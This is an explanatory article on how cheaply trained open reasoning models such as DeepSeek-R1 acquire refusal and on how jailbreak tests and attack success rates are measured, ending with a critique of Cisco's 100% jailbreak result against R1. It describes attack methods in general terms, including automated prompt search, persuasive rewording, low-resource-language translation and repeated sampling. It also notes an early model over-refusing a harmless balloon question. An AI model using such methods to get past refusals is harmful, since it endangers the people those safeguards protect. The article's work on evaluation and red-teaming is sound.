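# Harmful-prompt testing of cheaply trained open reasoning models

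## How cheap reasoning models are made and where refusal comes from

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models well known in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which came close to o1 on mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model like this. The company also reported training costs far below commentators' usual estimates for its rivals.

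Security researchers soon began sending R1 harmful requests. Developers train chat models to refuse help with things like weapons or fraud, and a harmful-prompt test measures how often the models do refuse. The tester may send a direct request or a jailbreak, which rewords or reframes the request to get past the refusal. The networking company Cisco reported a 100% success rate for its jailbreaks against R1 and suggested that R1's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Judging that suggestion requires knowing how a model learns to refuse.

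### From base model to chat model

Developers first pre-train a network on trillions of words of text, adjusting its weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces a base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the foundation of R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A base model continues documents, so when given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The pre-training objective does not reward the model for refusing requests.

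Post-training turns a pretrained model into a chat model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, some of which decline harmful requests. In preference training, it learns to make the better of two responses to the same prompt more probable. For a harmful prompt, the better response is usually the refusal.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, makes it unusually easy to see when a model learns to refuse, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the intermediate versions and the data with *Olmo 3*. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and had another language model judge whether each final answer gave real help. The base model's unsafe rate was 39.0%. The chat version's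 rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, and 3.9% after all the later stages. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier open recipe, reports a similar pattern on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Its 8-billion-parameter model had a refusal score of 98.4 after fine-tuning, 94.4 after preference training and 94.7 at the end. In both recipes, most of the refusal came from supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages slightly reduced it.

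Even before post-training, though, base models show some signs of recognizing harm and refusing. Olmo's base version gave harmful help in 39% of cases. Some of the rest were probably failures of ability, since a rambling continuation is no help. But *MLLMEraser* (2025) describes a case in which the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B refuses sensitive requests with no dedicated safety training, and *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found neurons in four Qwen3 base models whose activity already separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. One likely source of this behavior is web text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper on the model, reports that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and these presumably included refusals. Post-training seems to teach a model to refuse when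 it recognizes harm, more than it teaches the model to recognize harm.

### Two ways to train reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The model writes sixteen attempts, each with its own working. A checker looks only at the final number and gives 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

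$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its "advantage". If four of the sixteen attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. The reward doesn't depend on the working, but a style of working becomes more common if it tends to lead to the correct answer, 408. RLVR on mathematics and code includes no harmful requests, because they have no numerical answer to check, so any change in refusal is a side effect.

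Distillation here means fine-tuning a smaller model, the student, on text written by a stronger one, the teacher. For example, if the teacher is asked how far a train goes in five hours when it covers 180 km in two, it writes out that the speed is 90 km/h and the distance is 450 km. The student trains on that text, token by token, until it can produce similar text unaided. Nobody has to check the answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the traces correct, yet the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The student learns the style of the text whether or not the answers are right. If every example is an attempt to solve a problem, the student gets no practice in declining.

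### The making of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to V3-Base. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the chain of thought in the right format. The training used no safety data or safety reward. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

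DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero's weights. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand chains of thought that R1-Zero had generated and that DeepSeek-V3 (the chat model) and human annotators had cleaned up. It then ran a round of reinforcement learning, again with rewards that rules could compute, plus one for sticking to a single language. DeepSeek used the resulting model mainly to generate training data. It sampled many responses and kept the correct ones, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them reused from V3's fine-tuning set. Finally, it fine-tuned the original V3-Base on all 800,000 examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning.

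Safety training, as far as the paper describes it, happens in this last round. Guo and colleagues trained a safety reward model, a separate network that scores the whole response, including the chain of thought, on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The reinforcement learning data included 12,000 questions on harmlessness. However, they used the general prompts and preference-based rewards, including the safety reward, only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps. They kept this part short because, they report, a model trained longer against a learned reward finds ways to raise its score without getting better.

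DeepSeek therefore did some safety training, but it was short and came last. It is harder to say how many of the 200,000 general examples were refusals. Neither DeepSeek paper lists a safety category when describing the fine-tuning data, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that the company had not fully disclosed how it acquired the data used to train R1 from V3.

Two details of this pipeline matter for any comparison. First, R1 and the chat model V3 were trained from the same base model, so V3 is not R1's start model (the model from which a given round of training began). V3's fine-tuning set also contains reasoning data generated with an internal R1 model. Second, DeepSeek made the distilled versions of R1 by fine-tuning six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Those examples were produced before the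 second round of reinforcement learning, so R1's safety reward did not affect the distilled models, either directly or through the examples.

### What "cheap" refers to

Guo and colleagues report that the reasoning stage took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. This total excludes the cost of the base model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts that cost at $5.576 million, almost all of it for pre-training; post-training cost $10,000. Both figures cover only the official runs. The V3 total leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 cost table does not list the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

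Cisco wrote that R1 "was reportedly trained for approximately $6 million". That figure is close to the cost of training V3, or of V3 and the reasoning stage together ($5.87 million), and is about twenty times the cost of the reasoning stage alone.

Other published figures fall in the same range. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision guide for governments, lists $0.53 million for the reinforcement learning stage of MiniMax-M1, another open-weight reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think cost $2.75 million from start to finish, with about nine of the 56 days spent on post-training.

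Small academic fine-tunes cost far less still. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $14. This excludes the queries to Gemini and what Alibaba had spent on the Qwen model itself. At that price, a group that had no part in training a model to refuse can add reasoning to it, and that group may have no safety data to mix in.

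Low spending on compute does not by itself explain weak refusal. DeepSeek's $82,000 run included 400 steps with a safety reward, and more fine-tuning examples would have added little to the GPU bill. The GPU figures omit the labour of writing safety guidelines and labelling responses, which may well cost more.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Refusal learned in a model's weights is a model-level safeguard. Whoever serves the model can add system-level safeguards, which are filters around it. DeepSeek's own service checks each user query against a list of keywords, passes flagged conversations to V3 with written safety standards, and withdraws the reply if V3 finds a breach.

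On the company's in-house set of 1,120 test questions, Guo and colleagues counted 25.2% of R1's responses as unsafe without the filter and 8.5% with it. When they wrapped the questions in jailbreaks, the figures were 85.9% and 4.3%. Someone who downloads the weights gets the unfiltered model. Testers usually access closed models through the developer's service, which includes filters, so a table that compares R1's downloaded weights with a closed model may be comparing an unfiltered model with a filtered one.

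### Two explanations

One explanation for high compliance is that reasoning training removes a model's existing tendency to refuse. Cisco's remark about compromised mechanisms implies this, and research on ordinary fine-tuning makes it plausible. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 138 runs that fine-tuned already-aligned models on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. A simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the models' internal activity, even though refusal had weakened. The training method may also matter, since *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that RLVR can improve reasoning without degrading safety.

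The rival explanation is that the developer never trained the model thoroughly to refuse. Many models with no reasoning training also fail to refuse harmful requests reliably. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an ordinary chat model, complied with about 70% of harmful requests. R1's safety stage, which was brief and came late in training, also fits this explanation. Developers can include safety in reasoning training instead of leaving it until the end. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes a recent open model, lists safety alongside mathematics and code among the training environments in the model's main RLVR stage.

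Researchers can tell the explanations apart by testing a reasoning model and its start model with the same requests and the same judge. If training removed refusal, the reasoning model should comply clearly more often than its start model. If the start model never learned to refuse, the two should comply about equally often. Both explanations can apply to one model, since lightly trained refusal may be the easiest to lose. R1 is a poor test case because its start model, V3-Base, had no refusal training to lose.

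Olmo 3's chat version, Instruct, is a misleading baseline for judging how reasoning training affects safety, because it was trained on reasoning examples too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) points out that Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned version of Think, the reasoning model. In measurements by Latif and colleagues, the finished Think model had an unsafe rate of 7.6%, against 3.9% for Instruct. Fine-tuning the base model on the reasoning examples, about 2.3 million traces written by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B (another open reasoning model), cut its unsafe rate from 39.0% to 8.9%. Instruct's further training on other data then lowered the rate to 3.0%. Distillation from R1 therefore does not have to leave a model less safe than it started.

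The public models most similar to R1-Zero are the Olmo versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Latif and colleagues found a rate of 39.0% for the base model, 35.1% after training on mathematics, 25.7% after code, 10.3% after instruction following and 55.7% after a general mix. On a second benchmark, the mathematics version did slightly worse than the base model instead of slightly better. Each prompt got only one response, so small gaps like this are weak evidence. The large gaps go in both directions, so reinforcement learning by itself probably doesn't have a single effect on refusal.

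## HarmBench and how attack success is counted

To compare how often a reasoning model and its start model comply, researchers usually measure each one's attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which the model gave a response judged harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier or a language model. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that earlier studies had run such tests in at least nine different ways, and built a benchmark that fixes the requests, the attacks and the judge. Cisco drew the 50 prompts it sent to R1 from this benchmark.

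### What HarmBench contains

HarmBench has 510 "behaviours", each a short description of something harmful that a user might ask for. Of these, 400 use text alone and 110 include an image. Mazeika and colleagues wrote them guided by the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. The behaviours cover seven subjects: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. The team tried to leave out requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as requests for encryption code, which is useful to ransomware authors but also to ordinary security developers.

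The text behaviours form three subsets. The 200 standard behaviours are self-contained requests. The 100 contextual behaviours come with a passage of background, such as a profile of a voter, and ask for something harmful that depends on it. The 100 copyright behaviours ask for the text of protected books or song lyrics. Contextual requests are harder to satisfy with a search engine. A team member searched Google for 20 contextual behaviours and 20 from AdvBench, an older set, and the search was enough for half of the AdvBench behaviours and none of the contextual ones.

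Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods from 12 papers. The simplest is the direct request, which serves as the baseline. Some methods use the model's weights to search for a string of text that makes compliance more likely. In others, a second language model writes and revises the prompts. The methods also include persuasive rewordings and fixed templates that people had shared online.

HarmBench has two kinds of judge. For copyright behaviours, a program checks whether the response contains the protected text. For the rest, the judge is a Llama 2 13B model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 responses.

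The table gives some of their results for models from 2023. The first three columns are ASRs for direct requests, and the last is the highest ASR any of the attacks reached on the standard behaviours.

| Model | Standard | Contextual | Copyright | Strongest attack, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0% | 20.0% | 3.0% | 81.9% |
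| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0% | 52.0% | 12.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 46.0% | 86.0% | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 86.0% | 11.0% | 97.5% |

None of these is a reasoning model, yet Zephyr complied with most direct requests. Its developers had fine-tuned it from the Mistral 7B base model to be helpful, without training it to avoid harmful outputs. Mazeika and colleagues also found that ASR hardly varied with size within a model family but varied widely between families. They attributed this pattern to training data and methods.

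### Other sets of prompts

AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), and its usual version has 520 harmful instructions. Many repeat each other, and Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts with checkable answers and scores how useful a response would be to the person asking.

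*SORRY-Bench* (2024), the source of the unsafe requests that Latif and colleagues gave to Olmo, mainly tests whether a model refuses. *XSTest* (2023) tests whether a model wrongly refuses safe questions that look unsafe.

### A test from start to finish

Suppose a tester sends a model 200 direct requests, once each, and passes every response to a judge. If the judge marks 30 of the responses as harmful, the ASR is 30/200, or 15%. In general, for $N$ prompts,

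$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, f(x_i))$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $f(x_i)$ is the model's response to it, and $J$ is 1 if the judge marks the response as harmful and 0 if not. The arithmetic is simple, but the tester has made several choices before reaching it, and each of them can move the result.

The first is the sample of prompts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 10% of HarmBench's standard requests and 52% of its contextual ones, so the mix of the two largely determines the overall rate. Some sets also contain prompts that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 prompts on which ordinary chat models had direct-request ASRs of 31% to 52%. One of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one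 of the ten prompts about political activities, might break it for seven and would not break it for two.

The tester then decides whether to send the prompts as they are or to apply an attack. For GPT-4 Turbo, applying an attack raised the ASR from 7% to 82%. A low ASR for one attack also doesn't reliably predict a low ASR for another. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist one attack, which then succeeded 0% of the time on standard behaviours. A different attack, in which a second model revises the prompts, succeeded 76.5% of the time.

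Attack success can also depend on the model's settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. HarmBench uses no randomness, so a prompt always produces the same response. With some randomness, a model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 settings on Llama 2 chat models and found that the ASR for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. *XSTest* reports that the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, also changes how readily models refuse, though not consistently.

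The tester must also set a maximum response length. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and they fixed it at 512 tokens. That was plenty for the chat models of the time, but a reasoning model can easily use 512 tokens on its chain of thought, so a tester who kept the limit might never see a final answer.

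### One attempt or many

Many studies make several attempts at each prompt and count the prompt as a success if any of them works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.05$ and 30 attempts, this is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. The reported rate rises from 5% to 79% even though the model is no more likely to comply on any single attempt. A best-of-many ASR is therefore not comparable with a single-attempt ASR.

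The formula can't convert between single-attempt and best-of-30 ASR, because prompts differ in how likely they are to succeed. If a model always complies with 5% of the prompts and never with the rest, both rates are 5%. If every prompt instead has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, the single-attempt ASR is still 5%, but the best-of-30 ASR is 79%. A single-attempt ASR of 5% is therefore compatible with any best-of-30 ASR from 5% to 79%.

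Published comparisons have mixed the two. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The first figure counted the best of 392 responses per prompt, while the second counted a single response. They also sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 prompts described above, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study of the same model, the most successful of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, also counting the best of about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. Most of that jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from the number of attempts.

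Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw the same effect with 50 AdvBench requests. Llama 2 7B complied with none of them when asked once. When they sent each request 100 times, a judge that scores useful detail found at least one success for half of the requests. Repeated sampling tests whether the model will ever comply, rather than whether it complies on a single attempt. This is relevant because a determined user can also ask again.

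Judge errors also add up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful, a model that never complies will still have an ASR of about 45% over 30 independent attempts per prompt, because the judge will make at least one mistake on that share of prompts.

### What counts as success

Judges use different criteria for counting an attack as successful. The crudest search the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and count any response without one as a success. HarmBench's judge checks for a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour. Harmful code with bugs counts, as does a harmful answer with a warning attached, but a vague or very short answer does not. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate whether a model will attempt a harmful behaviour from how well it can carry it out.

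Souly and colleagues wanted to measure both. Their judge, a language model with written instructions, decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A partial answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has those ratings rescaled to 0.25 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so they would not count this answer, but HarmBench's judge might well classify it as a success.

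ASR can vary greatly with how responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, sent them to three models and translated the responses back. The attack had an ASR of 96.0% when judged by refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by StrongREJECT's instructions. They read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request into English, neither refusing nor helping.

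The ASR depends heavily on the threshold for counting partial answers as successes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the harm of responses from 1 to 5. The ASR was 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5.

Reasoning models raise a further problem, because the chain of thought may contain harmful detail even when the final answer is a refusal. HarmBench's criteria predate these models and don't cover this case. Practice since then varies. Latif and colleagues had only Olmo's final answers judged, while DeepSeek's safety reward model scored R1's whole response. There is good reason to include the chain of thought of an open-weight model, since anyone who runs the model can read it. But the chain of thought may discuss a harmful request at length before the model refuses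 it, and a judge could mistake this for compliance. It would be best to report two rates, one for the final answer and one for the whole response.

### How well judges agree with people

The simplest measure of a judge is the share of responses on which it agrees with human labels. This can flatter a judge when most responses are refusals. If people label 95 of 100 responses as safe, a judge that marks everything as safe agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

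$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, explains that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that marks everything as safe has a kappa of 0.

In recent tests, the reliability of judges ranged from excellent to very poor. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 94.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.90 for its main judge on 97 responses, and kappas of 0.74 to 0.94 for three others. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. Accuracy was 70% for the weakest, 83% for HarmBench's judge and 93% for the best. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two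 Llama models under one attack and got kappas from 0.21 to 0.81. Their human labels came from one person, so some of the disagreement may come from her labelling.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses and found that four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, it labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out plain refusals, the easiest responses to classify.

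The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different mixes of easy and hard cases. In the data of Wan and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and nearly all of those were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator labelled as successes. Judges are good at recognizing a flat refusal and much worse at deciding whether a strange or half-helpful response is harmful. Jailbreaks produce many such responses and direct requests probably produce fewer, though *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that direct requests to one Llama model were among the hardest cases in its filtered sample.

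How judge errors affect a comparison depends on whether they are the same for both models. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marks as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Eiras and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.22 for HarmBench's judge. With those error rates, a model that truly complies 10% of the time would get an attack success rate of about 29%, and one that complies 90% of the time would get about 81%. The measured gap would be 53 points, compared with a true gap of 80. If the error rates are the same for both models, a judge that is better than chance understates the gap between them but doesn't create one where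 none exists.

When a judge's error rates differ between systems, they create gaps in ASR. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both comply half the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet one gets an ASR of 46% and the other 60%, because the judge's mistakes lean towards "safe" for the first and "harmful" for the second. Wan and colleagues found a real case. By their human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's. HarmBench's judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 2 look safer.

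Reasoning models may write differently from their start models, and style affects judges' verdicts. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that this did not change which ones were harmful. HarmBench's judge then missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%. Using the same judge for a reasoning model and its start model is therefore necessary but not quite enough for a fair comparison, so careful researchers also have people label some responses from each.

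### Small samples

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR from a sample of prompts is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, it would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which Wan and colleagues use, works well even when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ prompts, with $z = 1.96$, its limits are

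$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Observed ASR | Interval with 50 prompts | Interval with 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 7% | 0% to 1% |
| 50% | 37% to 63% | 45% to 55% |
| 100% | 93% to 100% | 99% to 100% |

Fifty prompts are enough to show that a model nearly always complies, as in Cisco's test of R1, but too few to show that a model is safe. A model that refused all 50 might still comply with one request in 15. Fifty is also too few for fine comparisons, since with 50 separate prompts for each model, rates of 40% and 60% are only just distinguishable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work warning that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

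Giving both models the same prompts can make it much easier to detect a difference in safety. Suppose one model complies with 30 of 50 prompts and the other with 20. If the 20 all fall within the 30, the models differ on ten prompts, and the first model is the one that complies each time. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 500 tests. But if the first model alone complied with 20 prompts and the second alone with 10, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in ten. The compliance rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each prompt to tell them apart.

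These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but near-duplicates are not. For an ASR of 50%, AdvBench's 520 prompts seem to give a margin of about 4 points either way, but the margin would be about 12 points if they carried only as much information as 58 distinct prompts.

### Measuring over-refusal

A model that refused every request would have an ASR of 0% and be useless, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *XSTest* describes an early version of Llama 2 that would not explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". The paper attributes such mistakes to models reacting too strongly to particular words.

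The two rates together show more about a training change than either does alone. Suppose reasoning training raises a model's ASR from 5% to 25%. If its over-refusal falls from 30% to 5% at the same time, the model may have become more willing to answer anything that looks risky. If over-refusal stays at 30%, the model still refuses as many harmless questions and has become worse at telling them from harmful ones. Likewise, safety training that brings the ASR back down to 5% has achieved little if the model now refuses half of all harmless questions.

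### Before comparing two published rates

Papers often leave out what a reader needs. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The safest comparison is between two models tested in the same study, with the same prompts, settings and judge. For rates from different studies, a reader should look for these details:

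- **Prompts:** which set and which subset the testers used, how many prompts they sent, and how they chose them.
- **Attack:** whether the requests were direct and, if not, which class of attack the testers used and whether they developed it against the same model.
- **Attempts:** how many responses the testers drew for each prompt, and whether one success was enough.
- **Settings:** the temperature, the system prompt and the length limit, and whether a reasoning model had room to finish.
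- **Access:** whether the testers ran the weights themselves or used a service with filters.
- **Judge:** the exact model and instructions, the cutoff for success, whether the judge saw the chain of thought, and how well it agreed with people on responses from the models under test.
- **Uncertainty and over-refusal:** a confidence interval for each rate, and the share of harmless requests that each model declined.

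## The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test of DeepSeek-R1

Cisco published its test of R1 as a blog post on 31 January 2025. The researchers came from the University of Pennsylvania and from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had acquired the year before. They claimed that an automated attack got past R1's refusal every time and, on very different evidence, that cheap training may be the reason.

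### How the team ran the test

The team drew 50 prompts uniformly at random from HarmBench and ran an automated search for jailbreaks against R1 and five other models. They set the temperature to 0. Software detected refusals, and people checked the apparent jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

Cisco defined the ASR as the share of the 50 behaviours for which the search found any jailbreak. For every figure in the post, one successful attempt was therefore enough for a behaviour to count, and Cisco did not say how many attempts the search made. It also did not report how often R1 would have refused the same 50 requests if asked directly.

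The post did not include the attack or R1's responses. A reader asked in the comments for a few benign examples of what R1 had written. Cisco described what it obtained as "an affirmative answer", which could mean detailed help or something vague. Without examples, people outside the team could not tell which R1 had given.

### The results

Cisco showed the rates in a chart. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* lists most of them, including those for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same 26% as o1-preview. Claude's 26% looks like a misprint, since Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives it 36%, and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model other than R1 and o1 between 36% and 96%. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for 50 prompts.

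| Model | Reasoning model | Open weights | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | Yes | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | No | 64% | 50% to 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | No | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| o1-preview | Yes | No | 26% | 16% to 40% |

ITPro also reports that the attack succeeded on 87.5% of cybercrime prompts for Claude, against an average of 26.24% in the other categories. Seven successes on eight cybercrime prompts and 11 on the other 42 would give almost exactly these percentages, for a total of 18 out of 50, or 36%. If those counts are right, Claude's supposed weakness on cybercrime is based on eight prompts, and the confidence interval for the attack's success rate on such prompts runs from 53% to 98%.

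Some press coverage was imprecise. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but it used 50 harmful requests and searched for a jailbreak for each. Other reports were more careful. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, pointed out that Llama had done almost as badly, and ITPro noted that no direct evidence linked R1's training to the result.

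### What 50 prompts can show

The sample is large enough to show that this attack nearly always works on R1, but too small to rank R1 below Llama. The attack succeeded on 50 prompts for one and 48 for the other, so there were two failures in 100 cases, both with Llama. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally vulnerable:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{50}{2}}{\binom{100}{2}} = 2 \times \frac{1225}{4950} \approx 0.49$$

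The fraction is the chance that both failures would occur in Llama's results, and doubling it includes the chance that both would occur in the other model's. Luck alone would produce a gap like this about half the time.

Comparing the models prompt by prompt doesn't help here. R1 resisted none of the prompts and the other model resisted two, so if the team used the same 50 prompts throughout, as the post implies, the models differed on two prompts. Two differences would fall in the same direction by chance half the time, again. GPT-4o resisted seven prompts that R1 did not, and seven differences would all fall in the same direction by chance in about one test in 64. The gaps between R1 and the remaining three models are far too large to be due to chance.

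### The follow-up paper

Cisco promised a second post about the attack, but the author page of Paul Kassianik, one of the researchers, lists nothing between the R1 post and February 2026. The follow-up seems to be a research paper by the same team, which Cisco (2025) describes as expanding on the R1 post in its roundup of AI threats for February.

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which language models write and revise the prompts. The team again used 50 HarmBench prompts at temperature 0, this time specifying that they came from the standard subset, which consists of self-contained requests. HarmBench's judge scored the responses, and the team checked every success by hand. R1's attack success rate was again 100%. For four of the five other models, the paper's main figures are identical to those in the post, so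 the January test was almost certainly a run of the same attack.

The exception is o1-preview, whose attack success rate rose from 26% in the post to 56% in the paper. That increase is too large to be chance, and presumably a stronger run of the attack explains it. As a result, Claude, an ordinary chat model, did best in the paper, at 36%.

The paper fills in the missing number of attempts as well. With the default settings, the search generates 240 prompts for each harmful request, and the team sent all of them to the target and counted one success as enough. Suppose a model gives in to only 1% of such prompts, each independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is then

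$$1 - 0.99^{240} \approx 0.91$$

If each prompt has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 240 independent prompts succeeds is above 99%. The 240 prompts are variations on each other, so they are not really independent, but the calculation shows that a best-of-240 rate is a poor measure of how readily a model complies. R1 may have complied with nearly every prompt or with only a few in each batch.

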